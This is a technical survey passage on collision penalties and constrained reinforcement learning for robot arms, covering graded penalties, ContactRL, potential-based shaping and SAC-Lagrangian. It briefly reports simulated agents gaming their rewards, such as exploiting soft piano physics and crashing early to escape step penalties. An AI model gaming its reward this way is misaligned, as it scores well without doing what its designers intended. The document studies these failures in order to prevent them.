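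### Flat and graded penalties

A flat penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every step in contact and nothing otherwise, so like any binary cost it does not change as the arm approaches a collision. Clearance beyond what is needed to avoid contact does not increase the reward, and because shorter paths usually earn more, the arm tends to learn paths close to the surface.

A penalty graded by distance starts before contact. *Fast Trajectory Planner with a Reinforcement Learning-based Controller for Robotic Manipulators* (2025) uses 0.1 × max(0, 1 − *x*/0.08), where *x* is a distance and both constants were chosen by trial and error. Each such penalty is at most 0.1 per step, whereas the main part of the reward rises by about 9 as the gripper's pose error falls from 1 to 0. A penalty this small by comparison can change the path only where a detour loses very little progress.

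Hao compared flat and graded penalties. The policy observed the gripper and the goal but not the pillars, which stood in nearly the same place in every episode and had a radius of 3 cm during training. The flat penalty was 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. The graded penalty for each pillar was 1.5 × ((8 − *x*)/8)², where *x* is the clearance in centimetres, and zero beyond 8 cm. It was therefore 1.5 at the surface and 0.375 at 4 cm. Hao trained the policies with PPO, then tested them with the original pillars and with thicker ones.

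| Penalty | Smallest clearance in training layout | Safe success, 3 cm radius | Safe success, 5.5 cm radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Flat, 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Flat, 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Flat, 0.2, plus graded term | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the flat penalty by 50 reduced collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% of episodes to 1.0%. It hardly helped with thick pillars, because in most seeds the policy still learned to pass close to the surface. The graded term produced a wide margin in every seed. It had a similar effect with off-policy methods, increasing clearance from 7.8 mm to 54.0 mm for SAC and from 8.3 mm to 64.3 mm for TD3. However, it also lengthened the path from 0.48 m to 0.57 m.

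The graded term also made collisions stop earlier in training. With it, half the PPO seeds had stopped colliding in tests by the first check, at 15,000 training steps, and did not start again. With the flat penalty alone, 21 of 30 seeds stopped for good within 150,000 steps, at a median of 120,000. These results come from one reaching task in which only the gripper's position counts and nothing physically blocks it, so they are better evidence of what the reward favours than of how a real arm would behave among real pillars.

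A collision penalty sometimes affects only how fast an agent learns. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), agents trained without the penalty at first exploited the simulated piano's soft-body physics to force their fingertips into it. They improved more slowly than agents with the penalty, but after about two million episodes both groups had the same score and the same fingertip technique, evidently because playing well required clean contact.

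### ContactRL

A distance penalty is of little use when the arm has to touch a person to do its job. In *ContactRL* (December 2025), a UR3e arm takes small objects, such as screws, from an open palm and must keep the force on the palm below 50 newtons. *ContactRL* trains the policy with SAC in simulation, using a flat 0.5 kg plate in place of the hand. The policy's inputs are the positions of the gripper and hand and the gripper's velocity, and its output is a small displacement. An episode ends when the robot grasps the object or after 150 steps.

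The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$R = w_r r_r + w_s r_s + w_j r_j + w_p r_p .$$

The reach term *r<sub>r</sub>* is the negative distance between the gripper and the hand, plus a bonus of 500 on contact. The safety term *r<sub>s</sub>* is zero until contact and then depends on the force *F*. The jerk term *r<sub>j</sub>* is the change in step size from one action to the next. The proximity term *r<sub>p</sub>* multiplies the length of each step by the relative distance from the hand, so large steps add more reward when the arm is far away.

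The paper writes the safety term as two formulas, one for forces up to 50 newtons and one for forces above, and describes them as a reward for gentle contact and a penalty for excessive force. Both simplify to

$$r_s = 50 - F .$$

The reward does not jump at the force limit. At the final weight of 2, a contact of 49 newtons adds 2 points and one of 51 newtons subtracts 2, both tiny amounts compared with the 500-point bonus. If the bonus and the force term are applied at the same time, a contact of 100 newtons still yields a total of 400 points, and the force must reach 300 newtons to cancel the bonus.

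The reward can still produce gentle contact because the agent usually has a choice between touching hard and touching softly. A contact at 10 newtons is worth 580 points, which is 180 more than one at 100 newtons. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step later reduces the value of the contact by about 1%, or roughly 6 points, while each newton removed adds 2. Slowing down therefore increases the agent's return whenever an extra step reduces the impact by at least 3 newtons. The limit of 50 newtons does not affect this trade-off. The force ends up far below the limit if a gentle approach takes few extra steps, but the same reward would favour exceeding the limit if it took many.

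The researchers trained agents with five sets of weights and evaluated them over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Variant | Reach | Safety | Jerk | Proximity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% of episodes above 50 N |
| RF2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13% above 50 N |
| RF3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Overly cautious movement |
| RF4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More even speed, but still an abrupt approach |
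| RF5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% above 50 N, median peak force below 10 N |

Moving from RF1 to RF2 removed three quarters of the violations without changing the reward or the completion time. Most of the rough contact in RF1 had apparently gained the agent nothing. When rough and gentle behavior earn nearly the same reward, a small safety term is enough to make the agent choose the gentle one.

The fall from 13% to 0.2% is harder to explain because three weights changed between RF2 and RF5. Doubling the safety weight alone made the arm too cautious. The proximity term may account for much of the fall, since RF4 lacked only that term and the arm still approached too fast. The term favours large steps far from the hand over large steps close to it, so it shapes the approach without measuring force, before the safety term has anything to measure. No variant used it without the force and jerk terms,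 so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Rewards with this many terms are easy to get wrong. Adjei and colleagues warn that they can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a badly specified objective without doing what the designer wanted. For example, *ContactRL* describes the jerk term as a penalty but prints it with a plus sign and a positive weight, so the formula as written would reward jerky motion. The trained arm moved more smoothly, which suggests that the code subtracts the term.

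### Penalties against constrained training

*ContactRL* also compares its final policy with two methods that train under a cost limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update so that expected cost stays within the limit, and SAC-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty weight during training. The results come from the same simulated handover.

| Method | Success | Violations | Violation rate | Mean force |
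|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 1 | 0.20% | 9.90 ± 14.70 N |
| CPO | 33.33% | 7 | 2.41% | 6.09 ± 44.02 N |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1 | 0.20% | 14.77 ± 29.55 N |

On these figures, the hand-designed reward was much better at the task than either baseline. It was safer than CPO, but its violation rate was the same as SAC-Lagrangian's. CPO had the lowest mean force but by far the largest spread, which suggests a few very hard impacts among many light touches.

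The paper's violation counts and percentages are inconsistent, however. It reports 1,000 evaluation episodes, in which one violation would be 0.10% and seven would be 0.70%. One violation at 0.20% implies 500 episodes, and seven at 2.41% imply about 290. Counting only successful episodes would give about 872 for ContactRL and 333 for CPO, which doesn't match either. The discrepancy is far too small to matter for the drop from 52% in the ablation, but it could matter for a comparison based on one violation against seven.

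The baselines may also have been tuned less than ContactRL. The ContactRL paper chose its method's weights from five variants, but for CPO and SAC-Lagrangian it reports no cost limit, definition of the cost or search over settings. A limit that is too strict can keep an agent away from the hand. CPO is also an on-policy method that generally needs more data than SAC, so CPO's 33% success rate could reflect too little training. A fairer comparison would have given each baseline a similar number of tuning runs. The experiment shows that a well-tuned penalty can work on this task, but it is weak evidence that penalties are better than constraints.

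### A 2018 test with DDPG

An older, much-cited comparison had the opposite result. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added penalties to DDPG in four simulated tasks, none involving a robot arm. In two tasks, a ball follows a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, a spaceship uses its thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends if the ball leaves its allowed region or the spaceship touches a wall.

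The penalty applied inside a margin along the boundary. It was −1 for the ball, which earned at most 1 per step, and −1,000 for the spaceship, which earned 1,000 for reaching its target. The box and the corridor were both 1 unit wide, and the researchers tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23 units, with ten seeds for each. After every training episode, they ran a test episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

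"Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" tests a reward penalty for coming within a set margin of a constraint limit, using DDPG on two ball tasks and two spaceship tasks. At every margin, a significant share of test episodes still violated a constraint. Wider margins were not consistently safer, and the best margin differed from task to task. Compared with plain DDPG, the penalty improved results in both ball tasks but worsened them in the spaceship tasks, where returns were heavily negative. The paper's proposed safety layer, which corrects actions before execution, had no violations in any of the four tasks.

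The set-up put penalties at a disadvantage in some ways. Targets for the ball could appear anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 along each side, so the widest margin covered some possible target positions. For the spaceship, the penalty for two steps in the margin was twice the reward for reaching the target. Dalal and colleagues varied the margin but used only one penalty size per domain, and DDPG was unstable even without a penalty. Later SAC results show that shaping can reduce violations to a small fraction of a percent on at least one arm task. Penalties are still difficult to tune, however, and an agent must break the limit many times before it learns anything from them.

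### When the penalty is too small

An agent with too small a penalty collides about as often as the reward-only baseline, and at the same point on the path, while its shaped return keeps rising. Raising the penalty weight may have no visible effect at first. In the two-route example, the collision rate is the same at any weight from 0 to just under 4, then drops to zero. So if doubling the weight changes nothing, that is a reason to keep raising it rather than conclude that penalties don't work on the task.

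Hao's flat penalty of 0.2 was probably in this range for many paths. Every step also carried a penalty of 0.05, so one step inside a pillar reduced the reward as much as four extra steps, before counting the reward for closeness to the goal. When Hao let the policy observe the position and size of the pillars, it still hit them in 13.5% of episodes at the radius it had trained on, which was no significant improvement on the policy that couldn't observe them. Hao suggests that a detour didn't increase the total reward, although no experiment tested this explanation.

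### When the penalty is too large

Standing still is usually the safest thing an arm can do. Suppose the slow route, worth 6, leads to a collision in one episode out of ten because of exploration noise. Its shaped return is 6 − 0.1*w*, so with any weight above 60 the arm does better by not moving. Early in training, when the arm is clumsier, half its attempts might end in a collision, and a weight of 12 would then make standing still equally good. An arm that has stopped moving collects no experience of doing the task well, so it may never learn to do it.

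When this happens, the cost curve looks excellent because collisions drop to almost zero, but the problem is visible in the success rate. When Hao doubled the weight of the graded term from 1.5 to 3, collisions with the thickest pillars fell to 1.4% of episodes, but three of the ten seeds never properly learned to reach the goal. Even at the original weight, two of 20 SAC seeds and two of 20 TD3 seeds reached it in fewer than half of their episodes. As a result, safe success with SAC at the training radius was 85.5% with the graded term, compared with 99.2% without it.

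This problem is especially likely in tasks that require contact. One simulated task in *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) is to press a button, possibly with parts of the arm other than the gripper. A heavy penalty on all contact would discourage the arm from touching the button. The penalty has to exclude the contacts that the task needs, or start low and increase once the arm has learned the basic movement.

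A very large penalty can also destabilise the critic. Its loss is a squared error, so each transition's influence on the update is proportional to its error. If 255 transitions in a batch of 256 have errors of about 1 and a single collision has an error of 1,000, the collision has nearly four times as much influence as all the others combined. Because a neural network generalises, the low value spreads to similar actions that were safe, and the actor avoids those as well. The signs are a critic loss that spikes whenever a batch contains a collision and value estimates that swing from one update to the next. This may have contributed to the trouble with the spaceship and to Hao's failed seeds, but neither paper reports the critic's errors. A moderate penalty that starts before contact gives the critic smaller and more frequent corrections.

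### Crashing to end the episode

When a collision ends the episode and every step has a negative reward, a one-time collision penalty may not be enough to stop the agent from colliding early. The critic's target for the last step is the reward minus the penalty, with no estimate of future rewards added, so colliding lets the agent avoid the negative rewards from the remaining steps.

Take an arm that receives −1 per step, pays 20 for a crash and still needs 60 steps to seat its part. Without discounting, its two options are worth

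$$\text{finish: } -60, \qquad\qquad \text{crash on the next step: } -1-20=-21 .$$

Crashing gives a return 39 points higher than finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from finishing rises to about −45, which is still lower than the return from crashing. If only 15 steps remained, the arm would finish. In the logs, crashes therefore cluster early in the episode or after difficult starting positions, and the average episode gets shorter while the shaped return improves.

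A crash penalty of 60 would fix this case, but a slower start needs a larger one, and large penalties bring back the problems with freezing and the critic. A completion bonus of 50 would also work by raising the value of finishing to −10, but only for an agent that has already learned how to finish. Hao's preliminary runs may illustrate this limitation. When collisions ended the episode, the agent without the graded term collided in 100% of training episodes. Hao treats this as a failure to learn without analysing it further, but the reward could explain it. An arm that wanders for 100 steps at 0.3 m from the goal loses about 35 points, while one that crashes loses 0.2. Reaching the goal gave a higher return than either, but a pillar blocked the straight path to every goal. Hao instead let the episodes continue after contact.

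The spaceship in the 2018 tests may have faced a similar choice. It received a penalty of 1,000 for every step in the margin, and the penalties stopped when it touched the wall. Braking and turning round could easily take more steps than drifting on into the wall.

A softer kind of termination lets the robot continue after a violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* uses PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. At each step, it computes a termination probability δ that grows with the size of the worst violation. Training multiplies the reward at that step, and all later ones, by 1 − δ, as if the episode might have ended there. Negative reward terms cause trouble again, because a violation shrinks the robot's loss. If a step has a reward of −4 and a violation sets δ to 0.5, the robot receives −2, and at a δ of 1 it receives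 0. The paper therefore writes every term as a bounded reward that never falls below zero. For example, it rewards smooth movement instead of penalizing jerky movement. A violation can then only reduce the robot's total reward.

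## What a reward term can and cannot enforce

A penalty works by changing which behaviour earns the highest return. Potential-based shaping, another well-known kind of reward term, can never do that, however large it is. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified it as the kind of term an engineer can add to a reward without altering the optimal policy. This makes shaping useful for speeding up learning, but it also prevents shaping from enforcing a collision limit.

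### Potential-based shaping

The engineer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number. For an arm, Φ might be higher when the gripper is closer to its target. At each step the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one,

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

When these terms are summed over an episode, the potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

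$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^tF_t=\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential does not depend on what the arm does. If the final potential is zero, shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Suppose an engineer tries to discourage collisions with a potential of −5 while the arm touches the fixture and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, moving into contact subtracts 5 from the reward and moving away adds 5 back. The fast route is still worth 10 and the slow one 6, so the agent still hits the fixture in every episode. Hao's graded penalty also depended on clearance, but it subtracted reward at every step near a pillar and never added it back, so it could change the best path.

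The same result holds for the critic. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, goes through the proof, which subtracts Φ(*s*) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal values *Q*\*. What remains is the same equation for the shaped problem, with

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the actions keep their ranking, including any ties. If two grasps were equally good and one of them brushes a bottle, the optimal policy can still choose either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives the same shift for values that include an entropy bonus. SAC's action probabilities depend only on differences between these values, so its optimal policy does not change either.

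Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a suboptimal policy look best. A term that stops collisions from increasing the return therefore has no general guarantee of preserving the optimal policy.

The condition on the final potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped agent prefers the state with no reward at any discount factor above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit, prevents this. If a collision ends the episode and the engineer has not set the potential to zero there, the −5 for touching the fixture is never cancelled,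 and the shaping term acts as an ordinary collision penalty.

Potential-based terms are still a good way to guide an arm towards its target. Klassen recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles. A potential-based term would have penalized the return leg. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed on a humanoid robot, though the terms were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary shaping terms and so easier to tune. On an arm with a collision penalty, a potential also shifts all returns equally, so the gap between the fast and slow routes stays at 4 and the engineer doesn't have to search for the penalty weight again.

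### A fixed weight on two routes

A fixed penalty does change the ranking of policies, but only in certain ways. If the arm takes the fast route with probability *p* and each collision costs *w*, its shaped return is

$$(10-w)p+6(1-p)=6+(4-w)p .$$

The shaped return is linear in *p*. It increases with *p* when *w* is below 4 and decreases when *w* is above 4, so the agent switches routes all at once as *w* crosses 4. When *w* is 4, the shaped return is 6 for every value of *p*.

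The engineer wants the best policy within the limit, which has *p* = 0.25 and an ordinary return of 7, but no fixed weight makes it the only optimal policy. At *w* = 4, it ties for optimal with a policy that collides in every episode and one that never collides.

A weight of 4 does reveal how good that policy is. Charge the arm only for cost above the limit, and the best it can do is

$$\max_{0\le p\le1}\big[6+4p-w(p-0.25)\big].$$

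This comes to 10 at *w* = 0, 7 at *w* = 4 and 7.5 at *w* = 6. Its minimum over all weights is 7, the best return the limit allows. This equality holds for constrained Markov decision processes in general and is called strong duality. It gives the best return but doesn't provide a policy that achieves it.

Fixed weights do better when a single route exactly meets the limit. Suppose a third route returns 8.5 and, because parts arrive in slightly different positions, hits the fixture in a quarter of episodes. Any weight between 2 and 10 would select it. The arm may also have a continuous range of speeds and clearances to choose from. If the best return at an average cost *c* were 6 + 4√*c*, a weight *w* would lead to a cost of 4/*w*². A weight of 4 would then give exactly the limit of 0.25, and a weight of 3.9 would exceed it only slightly, at 0.263. Smooth trade-offs like this may be one reason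 hand-tuned weights such as ContactRL's can work well. Fixed weights are less reliable when the good behaviours are far apart, like two routes on either side of a fixture, with nothing worthwhile in between.

### Why the best policy may have to be random

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. When the best policy within the limit is random, as with the two routes, that deterministic policy either breaks the limit or earns less return than the random one.

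*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with three places, *R*₀, *R*₁ and *R*₂. From *R*₀ the agent must move to *R*₁ or *R*₂, and from either of those it can stay put or return to *R*₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of *R*₁ and *R*₂, and as much of the rest as possible in *R*₀. Tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

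To remove the two constraints, give the agent 1 point for each step in *R*₀, λ₁ for each step in *R*₁ and λ₂ for each step in *R*₂. There are four cases to check:

- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to *R*₀ whenever it can and spends half its time there. Only half is left for the other two places, which need two thirds between them.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in *R*₁ for good and never monitors *R*₂.
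- If λ₂ is the larger and above 1, it stays in *R*₂. If they are equal and above 1, it settles in either.
- If both equal 1, every step earns the same, and every policy is optimal.

The coin-tossing policy is optimal only in the last case, where the reward does not favour any action over another. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, at the right weights, every optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalised one. If the constrained problem has no deterministic optimal policy, the penalised problem must therefore have more than one optimal policy. They expect such problems to be widespread. That is plausible for tasks with a few distinct options, but the proof does not show how common they are among real arm tasks.

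*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point for a larger class of problems that includes constrained ones. Not all of these problems can be expressed with a stationary reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action and never changes over time. This does not rule out using a penalty weight that changes or a state that contains more information. The monitoring problem has a deterministic solution with memory, which repeats the sequence *R*₀, *R*₁, *R*₁, *R*₀, *R*₂, *R*₂.

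### What an entropy bonus changes

SAC's entropy bonus breaks the tie between the two routes. If both routes earn the same bonus after the choice, the earlier formula for two grasps gives the fast route, at temperature α, a probability of

$$P_{\text{fast}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{(w-4)/\alpha}} .$$

Raising *w* now lowers the collision rate smoothly instead of all at once. To meet the limit, set the probability to 0.25, which requires the exponential to equal 3 and gives

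$$w=4+\alpha\ln 3\approx4+1.10\,\alpha .$$

At this weight the agent has an average return of 7 and meets the limit exactly, using nothing but a fixed penalty.

The right weight, however, depends on the temperature α. It is 5.10 at α = 1 and 4.22 at α = 0.2. SAC usually adjusts α during training, so a weight that was right early may be wrong later. If the temperature falls from 1 to 0.2 while the weight stays at 5.10, the arm takes the fast route in only 0.4% of episodes and loses nearly all the extra return. If the temperature rises from 0.2 to 1 while the weight stays at 4.22, the arm collides in 45% of episodes.

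A low temperature also makes the collision rate sensitive to small errors. At α = 0.2, raising the weight from 4 to 4.44 lowers the collision rate from 50% to 10%. An error of 0.44 in the critic's estimate of the gap between the routes would have the same effect, and the engineer cannot observe that error directly.

Another problem arises if the arm stops sampling its actions after training. If the policy chooses randomly between two routes, always taking the more likely one means always taking the slow route, for a return of 6. Averaging the routes is worse if they pass on opposite sides of the fixture, because the average path runs into it. SAC's standard actor has trouble representing such a choice at all, because it outputs a single bell-shaped distribution.

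### When the limit is zero

When the cost limit is zero, the problem with random policies disappears. In the two-route example, the best policy then always takes the slow route, and every weight above 4 selects it. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a much more general result. For a system with deterministic dynamics, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever possible. These policies also have the highest return of all safe policies, and this remains true for larger penalties.

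A cost limit of zero is easier to enforce with a penalty because it amounts to a ban on certain actions. Some states are not failures themselves but make failure unavoidable, such as an arm moving too fast to brake before it hits the fixture. The states from which failure can still be avoided form the viability kernel. Removing every action that leaves the kernel produces an ordinary unconstrained problem with a deterministic optimal policy. A penalty enforces the same ban if it makes leaving the kernel worse than staying in it.

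How large it has to be depends on how long failure can be delayed. Let *T* be the largest number of steps between the moment failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. A sufficient penalty is anything above

$$w^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

Here *R<sub>U</sub>* is the highest reward per step once failure is unavoidable. *R*<sub>out</sub> is the highest reward for an action that fails to keep the system in the kernel, *R*<sub>in</sub> is the lowest reward for one that does, and *V*<sub>min</sub> is the best safe policy's lowest value over all states in the kernel. The first term in the bracket accounts for all the reward the agent could still collect before failure. The factor in front compensates for discounting, which shrinks later penalties.

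Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the worst safe state has a value of 0, and a collision with the fixture can become unavoidable up to 20 steps before it happens. The formula then gives a required penalty of about 24.5 at γ = 0.99 and about 82 at γ = 0.9. The agent with the lower γ needs more than three times the penalty, although it has less future reward to gain.

The size of the penalty needed depends as much on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed optimal policies for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they also rewarded the satellite for being near the target height at any speed, the required penalty was 111. With a reward that was reduced for high speed and for thrust, it rose to 136. Engineers often reward a robot arm for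 being close to a part regardless of its speed, which may similarly reward positions from which the arm can no longer brake.

The theorem requires deterministic motion, an upper bound on *T*, and the exact optimal policy. In a neural network, the values of safe and unsafe states affect each other, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough. They also show that the result does not extend to limits above zero, using an example with a tie like the one between the two routes.

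Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, drop the assumption of deterministic motion and ask for less. Their safe policy is one that makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as small as possible, which may still be well above zero. They consider problems without a discount in which any unsafe state ends the episode, and replace the reward there with something below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

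*R*<sub>min</sub> and *R*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest rewards. *D* is the average episode length under the slowest policy. *C*, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, from 1 in a deterministic task down to 0 when actions make no difference. If *C* is 1, an arm with rewards between −1 and 0 and at most 60 steps to go needs a crash reward below −60. This matches the earlier example in which an arm crashed early to escape its step penalties. If *C* is 0.1, the threshold is −600.

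Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task reward. An arm that already earns the most reward on a safe path needs no penalty. *D* and *C* are hard to calculate in practice because they depend on all possible policies, which nobody can test. Their algorithm instead recalculates the penalty during training from the gap between the lowest and highest values the critic has estimated so far. They report that it outperformed constrained methods on a simulated point robot driving among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. The robot had no arm, and the learning algorithm was on-policy.

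An entropy bonus weakens the zero-limit result. In the two-route example, SAC collides in 1% of episodes at a weight of 4 + 4.6α and in 0.1% at 4 + 6.9α, but no finite weight brings the rate to zero. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove this for systems with finitely many states and actions and deterministic motion. They also prove that a large enough penalty brings the policy arbitrarily close to the constrained optimum, and that above a finite threshold the policy's most likely action in each state is safe. That threshold is 4 in the two-route example.

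The entropy bonus also encourages the agent to keep its distance from hazards, because a safe policy has fewer actions to choose from near a hazard and so earns a smaller bonus there. In a small grid world with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that a higher temperature moved the most likely path further from the edge, but also made the trip longer. Following that path without sampling also made the agent more robust to action noise.

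### Adding accumulated cost to the state

A reward can enforce more if the state records what has already happened. Suppose an arm moves four parts in one episode, each by a fast route that causes a collision or a slow route that doesn't, and the limit is one collision per episode. An ordinary penalty leads the arm to take the fast route every time, with four collisions and a return of 40, or the slow route every time, with no collisions and a return of 24. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route once and has a return of 28. To follow this policy, the arm needs a state that records whether it has already had a collision.

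Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, supply this information by adding the cost so far to the state. There is no penalty while the total stays within the limit. Once it goes over, the agent pays λ times the whole cost of the episode, including the part that was free until then. With the four parts, the possible totals are:

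| Collisions | Return | Penalty | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | 32 | 2λ | 32 − 2λ |
| 3 | 36 | 3λ | 36 − 3λ |
| 4 | 40 | 4λ | 40 − 4λ |

Any λ above 3 makes a single collision the best choice. The arm then averages 0.25 collisions and a return of 7 per part, matching the random policy on two routes, but its policy is deterministic and meets the limit in every episode. Any of the four parts can take the fast route without breaking the limit.

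Jiang and colleagues prove that an infinite λ corresponds to a limit on every episode, and that finite values are enough for weaker limits. If *G* is the difference between the best return with no limit and the best return when no episode may exceed the limit *d*, then a λ of at least *G*/(ε*d*) guarantees that the cost exceeds *d* with probability at most ε. They derive a similar threshold for a limit on expected cost. Both results guarantee only that the policy complies with the limit, and the policy can be too cautious. If each episode contains one part and the limit on average cost is 0.25, the threshold for expected cost is 16. At that λ, the agent always takes the slow route and earns 6 instead of 7.

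Two variants of the penalty do more to limit violations. If the penalty is a fixed amount per step instead of an amount based on cost, the policy is optimal for some limit on the probability of a violation. If the penalty applies only to the excess over *d*, the policy is optimal for some limit on the expected excess. In both cases λ determines the limit, but nobody knows in advance what limit a given λ will produce, so the engineer still has to train, measure and adjust.

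The method fits into SAC with few changes, since each transition in the replay buffer only needs the accumulated cost as an extra input. Jiang and colleagues divide the penalty by γ<sup>*t*</sup> so that late violations count in full, but this could cause trouble in long episodes. At γ = 0.99 and step 500, it multiplies the penalty by about 150, and large, rare penalties destabilise a critic. The policy also needs to know the time step, because the same violation has a different penalty at each step.

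Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add something else to the state, the penalty weight itself. They train a policy on many different weights, so that it knows the best behaviour for each, and keep updating the weight after training has finished. For a collision limit *d*, with *C<sub>k</sub>* collisions in episode *k* and a step size η, the update is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(C_k-d)\big).$$

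The trained policy takes the fast route when λ is below 4 and the slow route when it is above. If λ starts at 3.9, with η = 1 and *d* = 0.25, the arm takes the fast route and collides, and λ rises to 4.65. Three slow episodes bring it down to 4.40, 4.15 and 3.90, and then the arm takes the fast route again. It therefore collides in exactly one episode out of four and has an average return of 7. No fixed λ could produce this pattern, because it depends on λ keeping a running total of how far the arm is over or under its allowance.

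Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets the limit with probability one, and that the average return falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. The proof requires that some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin, and that the trained policy is optimal for every weight it is given. The long-run average can also meet the limit despite a bad start. If λ begins at 0 in the same example, the arm collides in each of the first six episodes. The deployed arm must count its own collisions reliably, because a missed collision leaves λ too low and allows another.

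In the main test, a simulated agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. The task had no other reward, so the test did not measure how much return the method loses by meeting the requirements.

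## Training against a limit with an adjustable multiplier

The right penalty weight depends on returns that nobody knows until the arm has trained, so it makes sense to adjust the weight during training. The algorithm starts with some weight, measures how often the arm collides, and raises the weight if this cost is above the limit or lowers it if the cost is below. A weight adjusted this way is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The more common method adjusts λ only during training and then deploys an ordinary policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues kept adjusting λ after training, using a policy that takes λ as an input.

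### SAC-Lagrangian step by step

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier to SAC. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) used an early version on a physical walking robot. In *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024), Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues give the equations for a version they tested on arms and other robots.

As in plain SAC, each round starts with a batch of old transitions from the replay buffer, which now also hold costs. The two reward critics keep their usual target, and the cost critic has a simpler one:

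$$y_R=r+\gamma\big[\min(\bar Q_1,\bar Q_2)(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big],\qquad y_C=c+\gamma_C\,\bar Q_C(s',a').$$

The cost target has no entropy term because it is used only to predict collisions. Honari and colleagues train two cost critics and use the higher estimate, so that errors tend to overestimate the risk of collision.

Costs are never negative, but a neural network's estimate of them can be. The actor is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it tends to favor actions with these erroneous estimates. In a SAC-Lagrangian run reported in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), true values could only lie between 0 and 100, but the cost critic's estimate fell to about −800 and the return collapsed. Flooring the estimate at zero prevented this.

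Next, the actor takes a step to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q_R(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_C(s,a)\big].$$

In the earlier seating example, scraping along the fixture had a return of 7.4 and a discounted cost of 4.0, while the clear path had a return of 6.7 and no cost. At λ = 0.1, scraping is worth 7.0 and the actor prefers it. At λ = 0.2 it is worth 6.6, and the actor prefers the clear path. The limit *d* does not appear in this comparison. It affects the actor only through the last step, the update of the multiplier:

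$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-d)\big).$$

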